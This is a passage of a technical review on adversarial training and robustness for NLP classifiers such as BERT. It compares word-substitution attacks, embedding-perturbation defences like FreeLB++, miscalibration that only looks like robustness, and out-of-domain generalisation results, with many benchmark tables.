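Altinisik and colleagues argue that training on word-level attacks harms generalisation because the attacks don't always preserve meaning, so the original label may be wrong for the altered text. Back-translation and SSMBA take the whole context into account, which would explain why they barely reduce accuracy. Embedding PGD makes changes far too small to reach another word's embedding, so the original labels still apply.

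They did not check any labels, and their results fit the explanation only in part. BERT-Attack's substitutions preserve meaning less often than those from counter-fitted vectors, so if the explanation is right, training on them should do more damage than A2T. Models trained on MR follow this order when tested on Yelp. On MR itself, BERT-Attack scores a point above A2T, and on IMDB the three word-level methods are nearly tied.

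Human judgements also make it doubtful that wrong labels are common enough in A2T's texts to be the explanation. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people labelled TextFooler's short reviews correctly about as often as the originals, and A2T filters its substitutions more strictly than TextFooler. The texts may instead be correctly labelled but oddly worded. TextFooler's replacements are often rare words, and if A2T's are too, a classifier trained partly on them may learn less about how people normally write. Having people relabel a few hundred altered training texts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

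To explain the gains from embedding PGD, Altinisik and colleagues looked at individual neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and checked whether the neurons most associated with a tag responded to words of that kind. For adjective neurons, 2 of the 15 top words were adjectives after ordinary training, and 6 of 10 were after PGD. For past-tense verbs, the matches fell from 5 of 5 to none. Predicting tags from the ten highest-ranked neurons alone scored 34.2% after ordinary training, 35.3% after PGD and 38.6% with the smoothness penalty. These differences are small and inconsistent, and come from a different task, so they only weakly support the claim that PGD improves accuracy by making neurons more specialised.

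### The same method with opposite results

A2T had opposite effects on IMDB in the two studies of it. Yoo and Qi found that it raised BERT's clean accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered TextFooler's success rate by 19 points. Altinisik and colleagues, who say they used the published settings, found that it lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised TextFooler's success rate by 6 points.

Yoo and Qi ran each model with three random seeds, while Altinisik and colleagues report no spread between seeds. Variation between runs could be large, since ordinary BERT trained on MR scored 90.60% on Yelp in one study and 87.06% in the other. That gap is about as large as the apparent 3.4-point drop with A2T in Altinisik and colleagues' version of the same test. Yoo and Qi also found a drop there, of 2.2 points, so the loss is probably real for BERT. RoBERTa showed no such loss, scoring 93.42% on Yelp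 without A2T and 93.45% with it, and BERT trained on Yelp gained 0.9 points on IMDB with A2T.

A2T-MLM, by contrast, lowered BERT's accuracy on every clean and out-of-domain test in both studies. How much word-level training hurts accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on where the substitutes come from. Altinisik and colleagues tested only one small BERT model, and only on sentiment classification, so their ranking may not hold for larger models or for tasks where a single word more easily changes the label.

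### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that protection against word substitution need not cost clean accuracy. Bouri and Saoud limit how strongly each output of a layer can react to each of its inputs. For a layer F, they compute a growth bound matrix M with

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for all inputs x,

so a perturbation δ changes output i by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss. For the logistic classifier, M is simply (2, 1), and changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 moves the logit by at most 0.3, which is exactly the worst case found earlier.

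The table shows their results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Certified (interval bounds) | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% |

Growth bounds protect models as well as the older methods do, without their loss of accuracy on clean text. This mostly held for an LSTM, although its clean accuracy on Yahoo questions fell from 74.7% to 73.0%. With BERT, accuracy on IMDB was 92.1% on clean text and 90.6% under TextFooler, a far smaller drop than for any other defence in the comparison. Bouri and Saoud derived their bounds for LSTM, convolutional and state-space layers but not for BERT's layers, so the BERT result is supported only by tests against one attack. *S-GBT* (2026) continues the work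 on growth bounds.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared training on token swaps with training on perturbed embeddings in models that score texts instead of classifying them. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers sort those passages, and reward models rate answers during language model training. The "edits" columns give the average number of steps a HotFlip attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512. The combined method adds typing errors and inserted sentences to both kinds of training.

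| Training | Retriever: quality | Edits | Reranker: quality | Edits | Reward model: quality | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 16 | 61.5 | 62 | 63.3 | 94 |
| HotFlip token swaps | 56.8 | 18 | 61.5 | 178 | 63.2 | 258 |
| Embedding PGD | 58.1 | 17 | 62.2 | 76 | 63.3 | 123 |
| Combined | 57.7 | 24 | 62.4 | 151 | 62.9 | 272 |

Embedding PGD improved the quality of the retriever and the reranker, while token swaps left quality about the same and protected the reranker and the reward model much better. Altinisik and colleagues describe a similar division, but here training on token swaps barely reduced quality. One difference is that Tamber and colleagues penalise the model only for scoring an altered text higher than the original, rather than training it to give both the same label or score, so a swap that spoils a good passage does no harm in training.

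## TextDefender: how well embedding perturbations protect against word substitution

TextDefender is a benchmark that runs the same word-substitution attacks, under the same limits, on classifiers trained with different defences. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because earlier papers had used different synonym lists, query limits and numbers of changed words, so their results weren't comparable. The best defence was FreeLB++, a modified version of FreeLB. On news articles attacked with TextFooler, BERT trained with FreeLB++ was 51.5% accurate, compared with 19.1% for ordinary BERT. But *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a model's accuracy under attack can rise by even more than this without the model becoming any harder to fool.

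### The rules of the benchmark

Li and colleagues tested FreeLB++ and ten existing defences, all with BERT, on AG News and IMDB. Four of the ten perturb embeddings: PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. TA-VAT adjusts the perturbation token by token, and InfoBERT adds a penalty based on information theory. Plain data augmentation and MixADA train on adversarial texts, and DNE and ASCC search the convex hull of a word's synonyms. SAFER and RanMASK classify many random versions of the input and combine the outputs. SAFER makes these versions by swapping in synonyms, and RanMASK by hiding words.

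The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with misspellings. Each attacked 1,000 test texts under four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The attack may consider at most 50 substitutes per word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% of those in an IMDB review.
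- It may make at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news article.

The similarity limit is the one TextFooler uses, which is much looser than the one Morris and colleagues needed before human judges agreed that the attacks preserved the meaning. So some of the attacks counted as successes here probably changed the correct label.

Defences were not allowed to use the attacker's synonym list. Attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and defenders took theirs from GloVe word vectors. When Li and colleagues lifted this rule for two methods that train on synonyms, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. The strong results in those methods' own papers thus depended partly on knowing which words the attacker would use.

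### Results on AG News and IMDB

The table leaves out TextBugger and MixADA, whose scores were mostly close to those of plain augmentation.

| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
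| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
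| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Ordinary FreeLB gives some protection against all the attacks, although its inventors designed it only to improve results on ordinary text. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than ordinary BERT's on both datasets, while that of DNE, ASCC and SAFER is lower.

FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under TextFooler, by a wide margin on AG News and by about six points on IMDB. But under BERT-Attack on AG News it scores 41.8%, about two points below ordinary FreeLB and nearly eight below RanMASK. On IMDB, its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is only 1.4 points, although Li and colleagues write that it beats every other method there by a large margin under all attacks. Each of these scores is based on 1,000 texts, so its standard error is about 1.5 points.

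### FreeLB++: no projection and more steps

FreeLB++ changes FreeLB in two ways. It drops the projection that returns the perturbation to a fixed radius, and it takes 30 ascent steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB instead of two or three. Without the projection, the step size α and the number of steps t limit the perturbation. Each step has length α, so after t steps from zero

‖δₜ‖ ≤ tα.

Since FreeLB needs one full pass per step, 30 steps take about thirty times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

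Li and colleagues also kept the projection and varied the radius on AG News.

| Radius | PGD: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

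A larger radius helps against TextFooler. For PGD, most of the gain comes between radii of 0.01 and 0.1. The last two rows are identical because the steps were too short to reach a radius of 1, so the projection had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack increase with the radius, but FreeLB's clean accuracy was half a point lower at radius 1 than at 0.01, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack did not improve.

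They also describe 0.01 as a usual radius and cite the FreeLB paper, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 there only for WNLI, a small GLUE task about what pronouns refer to. Their radii for the eight other tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.6. Ordinary FreeLB's benchmark score of 31.6% is close to the ablation result for 0.01, which suggests that the benchmark used a smaller radius than Zhu and colleagues recommend. Part of FreeLB++'s advantage may therefore come from restoring a larger radius, although the radii they chose for RoBERTa-large may not suit BERT.

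With the projection removed, clean accuracy peaked at five ascent steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that further steps produce inputs too unlike the originals to be useful for training.

Adding steps makes the perturbation longer and the search finer. To separate these effects, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, trained BERT with PGD while holding the product of step size and number of steps at 0.4. Accuracy under attack was highest with five or six steps, so making the search finer without lengthening the perturbation soon stops helping. On SST-2, larger steps raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy, and training failed to converge with the largest steps. The benchmark's finding that robustness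 comes with no loss of clean accuracy may therefore not hold for short sentences.

### Do the perturbations reach the substitutes?

These results also bear on the claim by Zhu and colleagues that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text. The claim holds only if the perturbation ball is large enough to contain the substitutes. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the original word has a logit of 0.8 and the worse of its two substitutes has one of 0.5. Perturbations within a ball of radius 0.1 can lower the logit only to 0.576, so the text attacker is stronger in that example.

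However, training on a ball can prepare a classifier for substitutes outside it if the classifier is nearly linear over the distance to them. The worse substitute lies 0.224 from the original word, but a perturbation of length 0.134 is enough to lower the logit to 0.5 because, unlike the substitute, it points in the direction that lowers the logit fastest.

Measured distances between embeddings suggest that most training radii are too small to contain a word substitution. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Euclidean distances are at least as large, and the nearest token is often not a synonym. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on a word-level defence,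 likewise describes the usual perturbation size of 0.5 as small compared with the shift from substituting one word.

FreeLB++'s perturbations probably do not reach as far as a full attack either. Raina and colleagues, who took their settings from the benchmark, list a step size of 0.03, so 30 steps cover at most 0.9. TextFooler may change 13 words in an average news article. If each substitution moved its word's embedding by only 0.5, the total change would have a length of 0.5 × √13 ≈ 1.8. FreeLB++ therefore seems to protect the classifier by making it less sensitive in the directions that harm it most, rather than by training it on points as far away as the attacker's texts.

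### Does the radius explain the conflicting results?

In the benchmark, PGD lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 88.8% to 72.3%. Altinisik and colleagues, however, found that their training did not protect the model. Their small perturbation radius can explain the difference. It was 0.003, a tenth of the smallest gap between tokens in BERT-tiny, and in the benchmark's ablation even a radius of 0.01 gave PGD only 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler, less than three points above ordinary BERT.

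The rise in the success rate, which also occurred on MR (from 82.1% to 87.8%), needs another explanation. The attack limits may partly explain it, because the benchmark lets attackers change only 10% of the words in an IMDB review, while Altinisik and colleagues mention no such cap. Training their models at several radii and attacking them under the benchmark's limits would show how much each difference matters.

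### Voting hides the search signal

SAFER and RanMASK classify up to 100 random versions of a text. They can then average the logits or count each prediction as a vote and report each class's share of the votes as its probability. The table gives accuracy on AG News, with separate results for RanMASK when it hides 5% and 90% of the words.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, votes |
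|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Switching SAFER to votes adds almost 47 points without any retraining. TextFooler relies on small changes in the probabilities to identify which words matter and which substitutes help. If all 100 versions vote for the same class, the reported probability is 100%, and it stays there until a substitution changes at least one vote. When no substitute lowers the probability, the attack leaves the word unchanged. RanMASK benefits much less from votes when it hides 90% of the words, probably because versions with so little text in common disagree more often, so the attack can still get useful information from the vote shares.

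Li and colleagues conclude that voting makes the attacker's search harder and so may make comparisons with other defences unfair. They recommend averaging logits to show that a defence works, and they did so in the main benchmark.

### Extreme confidence has the same effect

Raina and colleagues found a similar problem in single models. It concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A temperature T changes the confidence without retraining by dividing every logit z before the softmax:

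p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. Neither changes which class has the largest logit, so the predictions stay the same on both original and altered text.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a positive review a logit of 2 for "positive" and −2 for "negative", a gap of 4. Deleting one word narrows the gap to 3, and deleting a different word instead narrows it to 3.8.

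| Text | Gap | Probability of "positive" at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4 | 0.982 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Without the first word | 3 | 0.953 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Without the second word | 3.8 | 0.978 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At T = 1, the probability drops are 0.029 and 0.004, so TextFooler starts with the first word. At T = 0.1, all three probabilities round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Both words then have an importance of zero, and no substitute seems to help unless it nearly flips the prediction.

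Raina and colleagues describe the attacker's signal as noisy. In their tests on film reviews, TextFooler's word rankings for the original and the overconfident model had an average correlation of 0.29. With two classes, exact arithmetic would give the same ranking at every temperature, because the probability always increases with the gap between the two logits. Rounding is therefore probably the main reason the rankings differ.

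Rescaling the logits of DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model, after fine-tuning it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. Every adversarial text that fooled the original model still fools the rescaled one, so the gain in accuracy comes entirely from TextFooler's search finding fewer of these texts. Making the model extremely underconfident, with an average confidence of 50.00007%, raised accuracy under attack only to 21.0%.

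### How training can cause overconfidence by accident

Adversarial training can rescale the logits as a side effect. Raina and colleagues first noticed this in DDi, a method from image research that combines the gradients from several perturbations. DDi appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but the trained model's average confidence was 99.97%.

They traced the confidence to gradient normalisation, which divides the parameter gradient by its own length before every update. Gradient clipping, which is more common, shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a set length. DDi with clipping had an average confidence of 97.16%, about the same as ordinary training. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, with no adversary, raised its confidence to 99.96%. This is likely because batches the model already classifies correctly have tiny gradients, and normalisation gives them as much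 influence as other batches, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

An attacker can get past this obstacle by recalibrating the model. The attacker finds the temperature that minimises the loss on labelled texts not used in training, runs the attack on a copy of the model with its logits divided by that temperature, and submits the resulting texts to the original model. If this fails, the attacker can search directly for the temperature at which the attack works best, which was necessary for the underconfident model. The table gives accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over three runs.

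| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, standard | TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, logits rescaled afterwards | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

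Recalibration removes almost all the apparent robustness of the overconfident models. It makes no difference to PGD and FreeLB without normalised gradients, so overconfidence does not explain their small gains.

The attack requires access to the logits, since an attacker cannot recover them from probabilities rounded to 1. Reusing texts that fooled the ordinary model was much less effective, leaving DDi's accuracy at 52.5%. Extreme confidence may therefore hinder an attacker who sees only probabilities, but it does not reduce the number of texts that would fool the model.

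### How much protection remains

Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues leave it out of their results, so neither paper shows whether its 51.5% on AG News would hold after recalibration. There is reason to doubt that it would. On AG News, FreeLB++ scored 20 points higher than ordinary FreeLB under TextFooler but two points lower under BERT-Attack. Rescaling DeBERTa's logits had a similarly uneven effect, adding more than 36 points under TextFooler but only about 6 under BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to propose substitutes.

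Other results suggest that the gain is at least partly real. On IMDB, FreeLB++ improved on ordinary BERT by about 35 points under TextFooler and 34 under BERT-Attack. In Raina and colleagues' tests of DDi, taking more ascent steps left more robustness after recalibration. Recalibration reduced accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1% with three steps, but only from 40.1% to 31.2% with seven, well above the 20.4% of ordinary training. Rerunning the benchmark's attacks on a recalibrated FreeLB++ model would settle whether its gain is real, with little effort.

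For ordinary FreeLB, there are several independent measurements under TextFooler. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used the benchmark's code for FreeLB but their own settings.

| Dataset | Study | Model | Ordinary | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Li and colleagues | BERT | 19.1% | 31.6% |
| AG News | Zhu, Liu and colleagues | BERT | 20.5% | 32.3% |
| AG News | Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa | 31.6% | 44.1% |
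| IMDB | Li and colleagues | BERT | 10.3% | 29.4% |
| IMDB | Zhu, Liu and colleagues | BERT | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| QNLI | Zhu, Liu and colleagues | BERT | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| SST-2 | Zhu, Liu and colleagues | BERT | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| Twitter emotions | Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa | 5.8% | 4.9% |

FreeLB's gain on AG News is about 12 points in all three studies, which is good evidence that it is real, although Raina and colleagues give no recalibrated result for it. On short texts about opinions or feelings, FreeLB makes almost no difference. This may be because the topic of a news article shows in many of its words, while the sentiment of a single sentence may depend on one or two. The IMDB results differ between studies, and the ordinary BERT models already differ by 14 points on that dataset.

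Raina and colleagues list five steps of 0.03 and a maximum radius of 1 as their FreeLB settings. The projection can never act with these settings, so their version is in effect FreeLB++ with five steps instead of 30. Removing the projection is therefore not enough to protect a model on short reviews.

### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried temperature as a defence, dividing the logits by a large T during training but not afterwards. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 normally needs a gap of 4.6 between the logits. With T = 200 it needs a gap of 919, so the network has to push the classes much further apart.

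On Rotten Tomatoes, a temperature of T = 200 raised accuracy under the recalibrated TextFooler attack from 18.8% to 26.8%, a larger gain than FreeLB's, but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Combining FreeLB with the high temperature gave 25.2%, no better than the high temperature alone. Both models without FreeLB used normalised gradients, which Raina and colleagues found helped preserve clean accuracy at high temperatures.

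They suggest that a wider gap between the logits makes it harder for an attack to change the prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying every logit by 200 would widen the gap without changing any prediction. Training at a high temperature must also change how the network responds to different words, but they leave how it does so to future work.

The method does not always work. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under the attack from 32.3% to 38.3%. They have no explanation for the difference.

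## Tests on text from other domains

TextFooler and similar attacks alter test texts from the same source as the training texts. A classifier also has to handle unaltered text from other sources, such as phone reviews when it was trained on film reviews. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* that a model robust to small input perturbations also does well on such text, provided the text is close enough to the training text.

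### A theorem about nearby distributions

Yi and colleagues measure how far apart two kinds of text are with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. Their Theorem 1 uses a version called W∞, the longest single move in the best matching between the two collections. Suppose three training texts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and three new texts lie at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1. Under the best matching, every text moves by 0.1, so W∞ is 0.1. If the last new text lay at 5, W∞ would be 3. Real texts have thousands of embedding coordinates, and the length of a move is then the largest change in any coordinate.

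The theorem applies to a model whose loss f changes little near the training texts:

average over training texts x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2r of | f(x + δ) − f(x) | ] ≤ ε.

Take the distribution within distance r of the training distribution on which the model does worst. With probability at least 1 − θ, the model's average loss there differs from its average training loss by at most

ε + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) log 2 + 2 log(1/θ) ] / n ).

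Here n is the number of training texts, d the number of coordinates, M the largest possible loss, and D the largest distance between two inputs, summed over coordinates. The theorem assumes that the training texts are independent draws from one distribution, that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and that the loss is smooth and never exceeds M. It also assumes that the rule linking texts to labels stays the same in the new domain.

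The first step of the proof links the shift in distribution to adversarial training. If no text can move further than r, the worst new distribution is the one in which an adversary has moved every text to its worst point within r. The second step divides the input space into cells of width r. A new text in the same cell as a training text is at most r away from it, and the shift can add another r, so the model must be robust to a distance of 2r. The square root accounts for the chance that the training texts fill the cells unevenly.

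Yi and colleagues concede that the bound is uninformative when r is large, such as when moving from photographs to cartoons. The bound would cover a distant domain only if the model's loss stayed almost constant over a very wide region around each text. Such a region contains texts with other correct labels, so an accurate classifier cannot meet this condition with a small ε.

The bound is also uninformative at the small radius they used for BERT. They trained with a limit of 0.001 per coordinate, which makes r 0.0005. Even if D were only 1, the exponent would be about 8 million, and no training set could bring the square root below 1. No other real domain lies within that distance either. Judging by the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, changing even one word moves a text much further. The theorem gives a reason why robustness to perturbations might carry over to new text, but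 it does not predict how well a model will transfer between film reviews and phone reviews.

### BERT on captions, news, reviews and conversations

Yi and colleagues took their pairs of training and test sources from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They fine-tuned BERT-base both normally and with three-step PGD on the embeddings, limiting the PGD perturbations to a Euclidean radius of 1.0 or to 0.001 per coordinate. The table gives scores on the new source only, as correlations times 100 for STS-B and accuracy for the rest.

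| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | PGD, Euclidean radius | PGD, limit per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Image captions | Video captions | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| STS-B | Video captions | Image captions | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |
| STS-B | Headlines | News sentences | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| STS-B | News sentences | Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDB | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
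| Sentiment | IMDB | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| MNLI | Telephone calls | Letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| MNLI | Telephone calls | Face-to-face conversations | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |

PGD with a Euclidean radius helps on six of the eight pairs, with an average gain of 1.1 points, and PGD with a per-coordinate limit helps on seven, with an average gain of 1.5 points. The benefit is most consistent on sentiment and MNLI, where accuracy on the training source barely changes. For models trained on telephone calls, for example, accuracy on telephone calls was 83.01% with ordinary training, 83.16% with Euclidean PGD and 82.90% with per-coordinate PGD. The improvement on new text is therefore more than a general gain in accuracy.

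The results on STS-B are less clear. Yi and colleagues emphasise the gap between the score on the training source and the score on the new one, which PGD usually narrows, but partly by lowering the score on the training source. In the move from video to image captions, PGD with a limit per coordinate narrows the gap from 14.4 to 13.5 points, although the score on the new source falls by a point. The ordinary scores on the training sources, all between 97 and 99, are also much higher than the 92.4 that RoBERTa-large reaches on STS-B as a whole. The models may have been scored partly on texts they had trained on, which would make the gaps unreliable. The paper's table gives no spread over random seeds.

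The same paper's image experiments suggest which shifts adversarial training helps with most. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise, PGD training with a per-pixel limit raised accuracy from 34.75% to 80.18%. On photographs with reduced contrast, it lowered accuracy from 36.83% to 16.10%. Noise resembles the small changes used in training, while lower contrast changes the whole image in a coordinated way. A move from telephone calls to letters is probably more like the change in contrast, because it alters vocabulary and style throughout the text.

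Pre-training may already provide some of the robustness that adversarial training adds. When Yi and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of three networks of the same design, the output vectors moved most in a randomly initialised network, less in BERT and least in RoBERTa. They suggest that this explains the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that pre-trained models lose much less accuracy than older networks on text from new sources. If pre-training does provide this robustness, adversarial fine-tuning would have less to add in a stronger model.

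### Three kinds of shift

Researchers use "out-of-domain" for several kinds of test. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) distinguishes research on new domains, dataset biases and adversarial robustness. In a new domain, the topic, style or writer changes, as when a model trained on film reviews has to classify restaurant reviews. Tests for dataset bias contain examples on which a superficial rule that works in the training data gives the wrong answer. Adversarial tests use text that people or programs produced by looking for a model's mistakes.

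Training may affect performance differently under each of these shifts. A classifier could handle a new vocabulary and still rely on word overlap, and a good score on text that fooled an older model doesn't show that it would do well on medical notes. Several benchmarks nevertheless average scores across more than one kind of shift.

### BOSS: FreeLB on 15 test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests were too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks and 20 datasets. For each task, they chose one large and varied dataset for training and three others for testing. The test sets had to come from different sources, differ from the training set and from one another in content, and cause a clear drop in performance.

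The tests compared FreeLB with ordinary fine-tuning, using T5-base for most tasks and DeBERTa-base for finding names. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary fine-tuning score to the FreeLB score. The first three are classification tasks, scored by accuracy.

| Task | Training domain | Other domains | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon: 90.9 → 91.4 | DynaSent: 47.4 → 47.9 | SemEval: 49.9 → 47.9 | SST: 75.2 → 76.7 |
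| Toxic comments | Civil Comments: 87.2 → 85.6 | AdvCivil: 57.5 → 63.6 | Implicit Hate: 63.8 → 62.2 | ToxiGen: 68.8 → 68.0 |
| Entailment | MNLI: 89.4 → 89.8 | ANLI: 36.2 → 36.1 | ContractNLI: 37.1 → 40.9 | WANLI: 63.3 → 63.6 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD: 79.9 → 80.1 | CoNLL: 69.1 → 66.7 | E-NER: 48.0 → 50.8 | WNUT: 45.5 → 47.8 |
| Answering questions | SQuAD: 93.1 → 93.5 | AdvQA: 51.2 → 51.1 | NewsQA: 63.8 → 65.0 | SearchQA: 37.5 → 39.6 |

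FreeLB improves results on 9 of the 15 out-of-domain sets, and its average gain over all 15 is 0.9 points. Without AdvCivil, the average gain is 0.5 points. Within most tasks, it helps on some test sets and hurts on others. In sentiment classification, for example, it gains 1.5 points on SST's film reviews and loses 2.0 on SemEval's tweets.

The other methods did worse. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards probabilities slightly below 1, lowered the out-of-domain average by 0.2 points. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, lowered it by 0.4. EDA, which makes random edits to the training texts, cut accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4% to 65.6%. An ensemble method designed to counter dataset biases reduced performance on nearly every dataset it could be applied to. Yuan and colleagues conclude that FreeLB is the most effective of the five methods but that ordinary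 fine-tuning remains a strong baseline.

FreeLB's two largest gains are the hardest to interpret. One is a gain of six points on AdvCivil, which consists of toxicity examples altered by automatic attacks. T0-3B, a language model that Yuan and colleagues tested without training it on the task, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. This is probably because it called almost everything toxic, and most comments are harmless in Civil Comments but toxic in AdvCivil. If so, a classifier that becomes slightly more likely to call a comment toxic would lose accuracy on Civil Comments and gain it on AdvCivil, as FreeLB does. FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil may therefore come from predicting "toxic" more often rather than from better resistance to attacks.

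The baseline for this task is uncertain too. In the June 2023 version of the paper, the scores for ordinary fine-tuning and EDA are identical on all four toxicity datasets, so one row may be a copying error. A second table, which is meant to repeat the ordinary fine-tuning scores, gives 50.7% on AdvCivil instead of 57.5%.

On ContractNLI, where the task is to decide what a contract implies, two language models without task training both scored 46.29%. Such a close match is unlikely unless each model gave one answer throughout. FreeLB scored 40.9%, which is better than the 37.1% from ordinary training but, if this explanation is right, worse than giving the same answer to every question.

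### New sources of text

Pereira and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI and then, without further training, tested it on three datasets from other sources and on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. Their method, TAT, picks a wrong label for each example and perturbs the embeddings towards it. It more often picks labels that the model tends to confuse with the right one.

| Training | SNLI (image captions) | SciTail (science) | MedNLI (medical) | HANS (shortcuts) |
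|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 77.3% | 43.2% | 55.4% |
| FreeLB | 80.5% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| SMART-style penalty | 80.8% | 78.5% | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| TAT | 81.0% | 78.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% |

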